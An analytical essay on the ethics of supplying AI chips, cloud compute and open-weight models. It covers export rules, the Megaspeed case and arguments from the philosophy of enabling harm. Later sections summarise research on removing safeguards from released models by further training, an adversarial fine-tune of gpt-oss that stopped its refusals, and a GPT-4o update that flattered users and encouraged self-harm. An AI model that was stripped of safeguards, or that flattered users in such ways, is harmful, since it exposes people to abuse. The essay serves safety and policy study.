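A chip maker sees how many chips a buyer orders and where they are going, but it may not see even that when the chips are sold through server manufacturers and distributors, as they often are. The most useful warning sign is an order that doesn't fit the buyer. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, told exporters to be suspicious if a data centre lacked the power, cooling or space for the chips it wanted. The same reasoning counted against Direct Sales, which shipped a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could have used.

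Even when an order fits the buyer, the seller can learn little from it about how the chips will be used. The same ten thousand chips can search for new medicines or help to design weapons.

A cloud provider knows who pays for an account, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It can also see patterns in how the chips are used. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, whereas the computing needed to answer users' questions varies with the time of day. Providers don't normally look at content such as the data a customer uploads or the text its model produces. Contracts, privacy laws and encryption limit what they can read, and honest customers would be right to object if providers read everything.

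Both kinds of supplier are therefore more likely to notice a reckless developer than a small group of criminals. A gang that runs an existing model on one rented server looks like thousands of other small businesses.

### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, American export law was stricter about selling chips than about renting them out, although a company keeps more control over chips it rents out than over those it sells. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip could therefore still rent time on one in Malaysia.

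The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the exporter has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to give certain companies a significant volume of computing power. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau fears that they could train models to help develop weapons of mass destruction, or to carry out espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns.

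The export regulations define "knowledge" broadly. A company has it if it is aware of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer this awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts, so a seller can't protect itself by asking no questions.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when it appeared in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, a small fraction of the tens of thousands of chips that a leading developer uses to train a model, but far more than a criminal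 needs to run one.

The rule also applies after the chips are sold. If a data centre starts providing such customers with compute above the threshold a year after buying its chips, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if the original exporter had no reason to expect the change. Data centres that already do so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, because it does not think they pose the same threat.

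The Bureau now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

The rule corrects an odd feature of the old law, but it applies according to the customer's size and nationality, not its purpose or how careful it is. A shopkeeper who refused to serve people because of their accents would wrong most of them. A government has better grounds for such a rule, since it may have intelligence about how another state uses its companies, and it can grant licences case by case. But complying with the rule doesn't show a provider whether an American customer is carelessly training a dangerous model.

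### The allegations about Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, shows why the difference between renting and selling matters. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, it used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and rented the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. Wiley says the earlier export controls did not forbid this kind of remote access. Morrison Foerster reports that the Bureau now makes "contestable assertions" about the legality of past arrangements in which Chinese companies used chips remotely.

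The more serious allegation is that Megaspeed diverted the chips themselves to China. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the sequence of events, drawing partly on a statement by the Commerce and Justice departments:

- In 2024, US authorities opened an investigation after noticing activity which suggested that Megaspeed might have sent restricted chips to buyers in China.
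- In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's site.

The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other entities on a list of companies that cannot buy American AI chips without a licence. The department cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That is a weaker claim than saying they had diverted anything.

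Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country's own investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

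If Megaspeed did divert chips, Nvidia's responsibility depends largely on what it knew before investigators asked for its records. Once they asked, Nvidia had reason to suspect its customer, as the shopkeeper did, and it stopped selling within about a month. Megaspeed's purchases were very large, but unlike the doctor's morphine purchases, they had an obvious explanation, since Megaspeed was renting the chips out. A careful seller could have accepted that explanation and still checked that the chips were in the racks.

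### Keeping track of chips after the sale

Nvidia now plans to do more of this checking. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of customers' chips. The Bureau uses the records in its audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also says it will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery and apply the remote-access rule worldwide.

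Nvidia has created the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to both the chief executive and the board. Its board has also set up a standing committee on national security and export controls. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

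Fleet Intelligence gives a chip maker some of the knowledge a cloud provider has, but not the control. If a chip that should be in Johor turns up in Shenzhen, or stops reporting, Nvidia can ask questions and refuse the next order. But a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it remotely, or for what. A neocloud could pass every location check while renting all its chips to hackers, so it still has to know its customers.

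Chip makers could go further and build chips that they can switch off remotely. A sale would then be more like a rental, and the seller would lose the excuse that it can do nothing once the chips are sold. Nvidia rejected the idea in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a "kill switch" would give hackers and hostile governments a way to disable important systems. The objection is serious because the same chips may run hospitals and power grids. It applies much less to location checks, which can't turn anything off. A seller with good reason not to keep control of its chips should instead check buyers more carefully before the sale.

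### Should chip makers sell as widely as they can?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the company before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He held that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply fully.

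Chip makers also have a commercial reason to sell widely. Revenue from foreign customers pays for research, and most buyers want chips for harmless purposes. A university in Brazil or a hospital in Thailand is harmed when it is refused chips or has to wait a long time for a licence.

Some officials have argued that sales also create useful dependence. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips, though not its best ones, to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. But dependence protects potential victims only if the seller is willing to cut off customers who do harm. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that rivals would sell the same chips anyway, since buyers who can easily switch are not dependent. And renting gives a company more influence over customers than selling does, because a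 provider can withdraw compute that the customer is already using.

The senators who questioned Huang were unconvinced. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, warned companies not to put profit ahead of national security, and said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of spending years raising Nvidia's profits by endangering national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). She said she had never met an American of either party who thought the Chinese military should be able to use American AI against the United States.

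Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued against such sales even more strongly in January 2026, when he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. His company competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in restrictions, just as Nvidia has one in sales. The comparison is also strained, because chips, unlike nuclear weapons, have many peaceful uses.

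At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). In May 2025, he had said publicly that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator, questioned Huang's credibility and called on the committee to subpoena members of Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

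In his carefully worded main defence, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them to China or would do so. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing this. If that is right, Nvidia was unlike the shopkeeper who knew the plan. But a company can meet this standard by failing to form beliefs about its customers. Lepora and Goodin count a helper as complicit if it *should* have known about the wrong, and the export regulations treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A better defence would describe what Nvidia checked, when it checked and what it found.

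Huang also said that no company alone can stop smuggling. He is surely right, and this is a good reason not to blame Nvidia for every smuggled chip. But it doesn't reduce Nvidia's duty to take the precautions within its power.

Huang's claim that governments should set the limits also has some force. Governments have intelligence that companies lack, they can bind every seller at once, and voters can remove them. But a company that relies on this argument should not work to keep the limits loose. TechSpot reports that Huang had lobbied President Trump to keep them loose and to let Nvidia ship some chips directly to China.

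Governments can also be slow. The Bureau said its new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted publishing the rule "to the bitter end". If a supplier's only duty were compliance, its duty to potential victims would have changed on 19 November even though the danger to them had not. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies have to respect human rights whether or not governments do their part.

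### Screening cloud customers

Researchers had proposed that cloud providers check their customers well before the remote-access rule. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested a scheme in 2023 based on the "know your customer" rules for banks, which have to establish who their clients are and report suspicious transactions. Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They argued that a provider could take on four roles:

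- As a **securer**, it protects its customers' models and its own equipment from theft and attack.
- As a **record keeper**, it notes who uses large amounts of compute, so that a government can find out.
- As a **verifier**, it checks whether customers' activities match what they have declared and what the law allows.
- As an **enforcer**, it limits or withdraws service when a customer breaks the rules.

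Heim and colleagues thought providers could do much of this without reading anyone's data. Providers can often tell from the information they already hold for billing and maintenance whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much compute the customer has used. A provider could question only those customers whose work exceeds a certain size.

The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. The proposal would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalized it by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order on which its AI provisions were based.

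The remote-access rule has now introduced part of the idea by another route. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers, and they need a licence to serve restricted companies above the threshold. This makes them record keepers and, in a limited way, enforcers. The rule does not require them to verify that a large developer tests its models properly, or to report an American customer that doesn't.

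Customers could also evade the threshold, which applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and share their work. A customer could rent the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and have 7,000 in all. Training one model across separate sites is slower and harder, but running many copies of a finished model is not. Cloud providers can't each solve this problem alone, because each sees only what it rents out itself. Banks face the same problem when criminals split a large deposit into small ones, and they deal with it partly by reporting to an authority that can see all the deposits.

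Screening harms some innocent people. A small company with an unusual ownership structure may find that no provider will take it, and a dissident may have good reasons to hide their name from a foreign government. Checks that begin only at a high level of use avoid most of this harm but miss most small-scale misuse, so a provider still needs a way to receive and investigate warnings about its smaller customers.

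### Microsoft withdraws a service

Microsoft has already had to decide whether to stop serving a powerful customer. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources in the unit told the journalists that the recordings had helped the military prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft had announced in May that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people there.

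Microsoft commissioned a new review by an outside law firm. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, including evidence of how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands, and did not open the ministry's files.

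A provider can therefore learn enough to act without reading content, at least once somebody has told it where to look. Journalists, rather than Microsoft's own checks, uncovered the problem. Microsoft's policy of not reading customers' files protects millions of honest users, but a provider with such a policy relies heavily on warnings from outsiders and should make it easy for them and its own employees to raise concerns.

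The case also shows the limits of stopping supply. The *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the original story and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft's decision may have done little for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. It did end Microsoft's part in storing the recordings. Microsoft was also able to disable some of its services to Israel while continuing to provide cybersecurity. A company that had sold the unit servers could not have disabled them, although it could have refused to repair or replace them.

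### What the accounts of enabling require

The philosophical accounts of enabling apply differently to a chip maker and a cloud provider. The table covers cases in which the customer uses the compute to harm people.

| Account | Chip maker | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn: actions do harm | A sale is an action, so it needs a strong justification if the misuse was foreseeable | Opening an account is an action, but leaving it open may count only as allowing harm |
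| Foot: enabling is a way of allowing, and sustaining a way of doing | A sale made before any attack at most allows harm, but resupply during one may sustain it | Serving a customer during a known attack sustains it, so the provider must stop even at great cost |
| McMahan and Woollard: it matters whose barrier it is | Selling its own chips may only allow harm, but evading an export ban removes a barrier that belongs to others | Owning the machines is a weak excuse, because they take part in the attack |
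| Barry and Øverland: enabling is a third category | It must give up more than a bystander to avoid a dangerous sale | The same applies throughout the rental, and stopping usually takes a smaller sacrifice |
| Lepora and Goodin: complicity | It is complicit if it knew or should have known at the time of the sale | Its complicity grows if it continues to help after learning of the wrong |

Quinn's account gives the strangest result, because a provider that learns of an attack and leaves the machines running has only failed to act, so it might be judged less harshly than a seller who merely suspected misuse and sold anyway. His exception for objects that carry out the agent's purpose doesn't apply, because the machines are carrying out the customer's purpose. A provider could even improve its moral position by making its service fully automatic. This is a good reason to prefer Foot's idea of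 sustaining, or an account of complicity, when judging rentals.

None of these accounts excuses a supplier from protecting people when it can do so with little sacrifice. A chip maker should find out who ultimately owns a large buyer, compare the order with the building it is for, and make location checks a condition of sale where diversion is likely. When it has good evidence against a customer, it should stop supplying that customer and inform the authorities. A cloud provider should know who its largest customers are and write contracts that let it suspend them. It should also investigate credible warnings and, if they prove correct, promptly cut off the harmful part of the service.

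The accounts disagree when stopping is very expensive. Suppose a cloud provider gets 40% of its revenue from one developer, and learns that the developer is training a powerful model with almost no safety testing. Refusing to continue might bankrupt the provider. On Rickless's view, enabling is no harder to justify than standing by, so the provider might be justified in continuing. Barry and Øverland would ask it to give up more. Foot's stricter verdict on sustaining is hard to apply, because the developer has not yet hurt anyone. Even Kutz's account would count against a provider that had also invested in the developer and pressed it to release the model sooner. Like Bob with his sports car, the provider would deserve less sympathy if it had chosen to depend so heavily on one customer.

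## Releasing model weights that cannot be recalled

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its ChatGPT chatbot. People outside the company soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published four months later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from one website, Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered a serious fault in the model, it could publish a better one and ask everyone to switch, but anyone who preferred the old one could keep it.

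A chip maker that discovers a customer is dangerous can at least refuse the next order. Once someone has downloaded a model, they need nothing more from its developer, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Programs that screen a chatbot's questions and answers are separate from the model, so anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Safeguards trained into the model are harder to avoid, but users can remove them with further training, and thousands of altered versions without safeguards already exist. Casper and colleagues think that enough further training will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal burdensome.

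Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model by their skill and resources, from ordinary users who run whatever they find to teams as well equipped as the developer's own. Once one skilled person or team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, even the least skilled can download it. Developers therefore get little protection from the fact that most criminals couldn't alter a model themselves. The size of the largest models gives more protection, because few criminals have enough computing power to run them. People who mean no harm can also weaken the safeguards, since further training on ordinary data sometimes erodes them.

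### The developer's own barrier

Keeping a dangerous model secret protects people from others who might use it to hurt them. A developer who publishes the model removes that barrier.

A developer that releases its model's weights seems merely to allow whatever harm follows, like a laboratory that publishes its own secret method. McMahan's test supports this conclusion because the developer provided the secrecy and must maintain it by paying for secure computers, vetting staff and keeping out thieves. Woollard's test supports it because the secrecy belongs to the developer, and potential victims have no claim to it except that they need it.

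In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard argues that ownership matters, using a version of the burning building case in which nobody is malicious. A man needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped at the top of a building, but the only net is already in place to catch a stranger. Woollard thinks the man may take the net if it is his own, in which case he only allows the stranger to die, but may not take it if it belongs to the stranger. If the secrecy of a model's weights is like the man's own net, a developer with a good enough reason may release them.

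The reason would have to be very good. In another version, the man takes his net away only because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Woollard says many people would call this murder because he acts instead of just standing by, even though the net is his. So even on the more lenient classification, a developer that expected a release to kill people could not justify it by the publicity it would bring.

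### Who made the danger?

The man who owned the net in these cases had no part in the fire, but the developer of a dangerous model made both the danger and the barrier that contained it. Suppose a man breeds a savage dog and keeps it behind his own fence. He then takes the fence down to sell the timber, and the dog mauls his neighbour. It would be absurd for him to say that he had merely stopped protecting the neighbour.

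McMahan's and Woollard's accounts can both explain why this is absurd. McMahan's test is meant for people who withdraw aid they are still giving, and a man who contains his own dog isn't aiding his neighbour. On Woollard's account, everything the man did matters, not only what he did to the fence. He bred the dog and the dog attacked, and these positive facts link him to the injury. Likewise, if Bob had pushed the boulder towards Victor before parking his car in its way, he could not drive off and claim that he had only allowed Victor to die. The hangman who owns the trap door can't claim to be withdrawing aid if he also tied the noose, although he seemed to escape blame on McMahan's criteria.

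A dog attacks by itself, though, while a misused model does harm because a person decided to use it that way. The developer made something capable of harm, and the person who misused it made it a threat. If another person's free choice to do harm is what distinguishes enabling harm from doing it, the developer enables the harm. This is a serious form of enabling because the attacker uses what the developer made, just as the murderer used the shopkeeper's knife, and owning the knife did not excuse the shopkeeper. The dog is a closer comparison for a loss of control, in which a user starts a released model and it does something that no human chose.

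The case of the poisoned teapot also counts against leniency. If the woman who made the threat was obliged to do more than a passer-by to stop it, it would be odd if she were as free to stop containing it as a bystander is to withdraw a net. But Unruh thinks it is unclear how we should judge people who undo something they did earlier to prevent a harm.

### Giving up the power to change one's mind

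Unruh describes a more complicated case that closely resembles a release. A woman has started a threat that will kill five people. She can save them by pressing a button, but doing so will kill someone else. A second button would cancel the effects of the first, both good and bad. She foresees that she won't know whether to press the second button, so she considers pressing a third button in advance, which would disable the second and spare her the decision.

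Unruh argues that if we ought to reverse our wrong actions when we can, it is equally plausible that we ought not to make ourselves unable to reverse them. But the woman may disable the second button if it would be wrong to press it.

A developer that is unsure whether its model is safe should want to keep the power to withdraw it. But supporters of openness may think that withdrawal would sometimes be wrong, such as when a government presses the developer to cut off dissidents. Dissidents have reason to value a model that nobody can take back, so the permanence of a release is a benefit as well as a risk, provided that the model is safe enough to keep.

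Developers also have a reason to wait because, as Tse and colleagues point out, they can release a closed model later but can never recall an open one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its model is harmless and would save 100 lives a year for the four years before it became obsolete, and a 10% chance that releasing it would cause 1,000 more deaths than it prevented. Testing the model for six months would lose six months of the benefits.

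| The developer's choice | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|
| Never release the model | 0 |
| Release it now | 260 |
| Test it for six months, with tests that are certain to reveal any danger | 315 |
| Test it for six months, with tests that have a 50% chance of revealing any danger | 265 |

Releasing the model now is much better than never releasing it, but waiting for even mediocre tests is better still. The developer of a closed model would have less reason to wait, because it could launch at once and withdraw the service at the first sign of trouble. In the table, lives saved cancel out lives lost. Anyone who thinks it is worse to contribute to a death than to fail to prevent one has a stronger reason to wait.

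### How dangerous could someone make it?

Developers of open-weight models have often reported how frequently a new model refuses harmful requests, but users can alter the model, so its refusal rate is weak evidence of how safe it is. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker could not build such a model from scratch, but had technical experts, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing.

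The researchers trained a version of gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. It then refused almost none, and was about as capable as before. They also trained the model to be as good as possible at breaking into computers and, with the help of a web browser, at biology. They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers and with o3, one of OpenAI's own closed models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the danger level it calls "High". A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat.

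On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On four further tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the altered model had not reached the High level in either field.

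This was the right kind of test, because it measured what an attacker could get out of the weights and not only how the model behaved at release. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones. Wallace and colleagues also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, which may have made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

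A more basic problem is that the researchers could test only the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better ones. This will usually matter little, because those attackers will also have better models to start from, but it would matter a great deal if a developer released a model more dangerous than anything published for years afterwards.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

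A user can remove a model's refusals more easily than they can teach it knowledge it never had. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers could make open-weight models safer by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, including one on unfiltered text for comparison.

For the other models, a program flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

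O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them further on text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack, and often within a few dozen. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They were no worse than the unfiltered model at unrelated tasks.

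Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information that somebody gave them, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences the researchers tried withstood an attack that combined such information with further training. The models were also far weaker than the leading ones. The researchers had trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half the questions correctly on a four-choice test of relevant biology, where guessing would score a quarter.

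OpenAI's results were less encouraging. It had filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the text from several biological collections. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way. Casper and colleagues infer that filtering may work only if developers do it the right way, and note that developers publish too little about their filters for exact comparisons. Perhaps a model can learn a subject from half the usual text. Filtering may be least useful in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

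Filtering training data is cheap and has to happen before release, so a developer that didn't try it can't excuse itself by saying that nobody can control a model once it is public. But a strict filter removes harmless research along with the dangerous kind, and a model trained on little virus research is less useful to people who develop vaccines.

### Abusive images

People fear that open-weight models will be used in biological attacks, but other misuse is already common. Offenders use image-generating models to make sexual images of children, and Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for this. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be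 criminal.

Such images can harm children even if nobody took a photograph. Some offenders put the faces of real children into them, and the police may spend time searching for a victim who doesn't exist instead of helping a real one. Governments can prosecute the people who make the images, and websites can delete the altered models, but nobody can withdraw the copies that offenders already have.

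The developers of early image models might say that they had no warning, but a developer that releases one today can be almost certain that somebody will try to use the model to produce abusive images, although it will never know who. It therefore has good reason to remove abusive and sexual images from the training data, and to check whether a determined person could still make the model produce abusive images. If so, it should not release the weights. Even if offenders already have other models, a better one can add to the harm by producing more realistic images, or videos.

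### What openness is good for

Releasing a model's weights benefits many people besides the developer. Researchers who study a model's inner workings often need the weights, and DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent safety researchers examine a model close to the best of its time. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers, without sending patients' records to an AI company. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it, and security teams can use one to look for flaws in their own systems.

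Releasing model weights also spreads power. If a few companies control the best AI systems, they can raise prices, change the rules or refuse to serve people they dislike. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander (2026) compares people who own their AI to free yeomen and people who depend on AI companies to serfs.

These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found little research on what open-weight models contribute to the economy. They cite a European Commission estimate that open science in general was worth €65–95 billion a year to the European Union, and think it plausible that open-weight models will have similar benefits.

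Because so many of the benefits go to other people, a developer can appeal to the greater good as well as to its own interests. That appeal justifies enabling harm more easily than doing harm, at least on Barry and Øverland's view. But it supports unrestricted release only if a more limited release would lose the benefits. A developer can give researchers access under a contract, or let a hospital download the weights after verifying the hospital's identity. Neither arrangement allows people to use the model anonymously or without the developer's approval, so those are the benefits to weigh against the extra risk of unrestricted release.

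### Who has to prove what?

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the federal government not to restrict open-weight models for the time being, because it thought there was too little evidence to justify doing so. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Models have since become far more capable, and people still disagree about how much evidence would justify restrictions.

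Özcan and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who want to release a model. They propose tiers of openness, in which a developer may open a model further only when there is credible evidence that people can manage the risks. They complain that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also doubt that licences offer much protection. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes.

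In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) puts the burden on those who want to stop a release. He founded Drupal, a free program for building websites, and argues that its developers are responsible for what they control, such as how they handle reports of security flaws, but not for someone using it to run a fraudulent site. He would likewise hold an AI developer responsible for its testing and its decision to release a model, a company that builds a product from the model for what the product can do without human approval, and a user for deliberate misuse.

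Buytaert counts the release itself as something the developer controls. Otherwise, this principle could seem to reward a developer for giving up control, because a developer that can no longer do anything would no longer be responsible. He accepts that, if a model made a catastrophe much easier, its release might be the last moment when anyone had meaningful control. Under the principle, the developer's responsibility at that moment would be especially heavy. The possibility of catastrophe also limits the Drupal comparison, since a fraudulent website can't kill thousands of people.

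Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only if it has clear evidence that the model would make a catastrophe much easier to cause than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

His view and the tiered approach conflict less than they seem to, because he is describing when a government may forbid a release, not when a developer should choose to hold back. A state should need strong evidence before it stops people from publishing, since it can abuse that power and its decisions bind everyone. But a developer can have a duty to keep a model closed even if a government would be wrong to force it to, just as a shopkeeper should refuse to sell a knife well before he has enough evidence to convict the customer.

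Alexander argues that people worried about AI safety should not campaign for a ban on open-weight models now. He expects these models to cause some harm, probably through hacking, and governments to react strongly before the harm becomes catastrophic. He thinks even biological attacks would probably get worse gradually, because AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would prompt a ban. He admits that such attacks may be too rare, and AI progress too fast, for the warning to come in time.

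A ban would also come too late for models that developers had already published. If progress is fast, the best open-weight model on the day of the ban may be much more dangerous than the one used in the attack that prompted it. And Alexander's argument is about how campaigners should use their political influence. Campaigners may reasonably wait for a small disaster to change people's minds, but that doesn't excuse a developer who helps cause one.

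There is a good case for an absolute rule against releasing the most dangerous models. Governments could agree to ban the release of weights that would help people create weapons of mass destruction, such as those of a model with an expert virologist's skills. Rival states might accept such a ban out of self-interest, as they accepted the treaty against biological weapons, because none of them wants terrorists to have a weapon that spreads by itself. A treaty would also remove the objection that if one developer holds back, someone in another country will release a similar model anyway. Deciding which models the treaty covered would be harder, since the same skills can help cure diseases.

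Loss of control is harder to assess. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their framework for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely. Alexander thinks nobody can permanently prevent an open-weight model from turning against people, because anyone can retrain it. But he expects closed models to stay about six months ahead, which would give their developers some time to warn people and prepare defences. This lead is reassuring only if the leading developers can control their own models, and he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to ensure this.

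### How developers now decide

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 turns the decision into three zones:

- **Green.** The risk is broadly acceptable, even after allowing for versions that other people might strip of their safeguards. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow.** The risk is tolerable only with further protection. The developer should release the model in stages, limit downloads to approved users, or offer the model as an online service while it decides about the weights.
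- **Red.** The risk is unacceptable, and the developer suspends or postpones the release.

To choose a zone, the developer considers what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do, who might obtain it and where they might use it. The developer then considers how well society could withstand the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Tse and colleagues set a lower threshold of danger for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can still monitor users and cut them off.

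This structure is sensible but leaves a great deal to judgment. The framework calls for a single overall assessment of these factors but gives no formula for combining them, and the developer making the assessment usually wants to release the model. The framework also treats society's ability to cope as varying from place to place, but a developer that publishes weights on the internet can't choose which places they reach. A model might be tolerable in a country with well-defended hospitals and still be very dangerous in one without them, and people in both countries will be exposed to it.

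Many of the methods a careful developer would need don't exist yet. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, including how to make safeguards last, how to test a model against people who alter it, and how to trace altered versions after release. Until researchers solve more of them, a developer should allow for a wide margin of error in its estimate of the risk. A staged release, like Z.ai's brief delay before publishing GLM-5.3, lets a developer learn something from a limited group of users first, but once it publishes the weights, it can no longer act on what it learns.

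### Hosts and modifiers

Most people download open-weight models from websites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. These hosts are suppliers too, and they keep some of the control that the developer gives up. A host can check uploaded files, show where a model came from, require users to identify themselves before downloading the riskiest models, and remove models.

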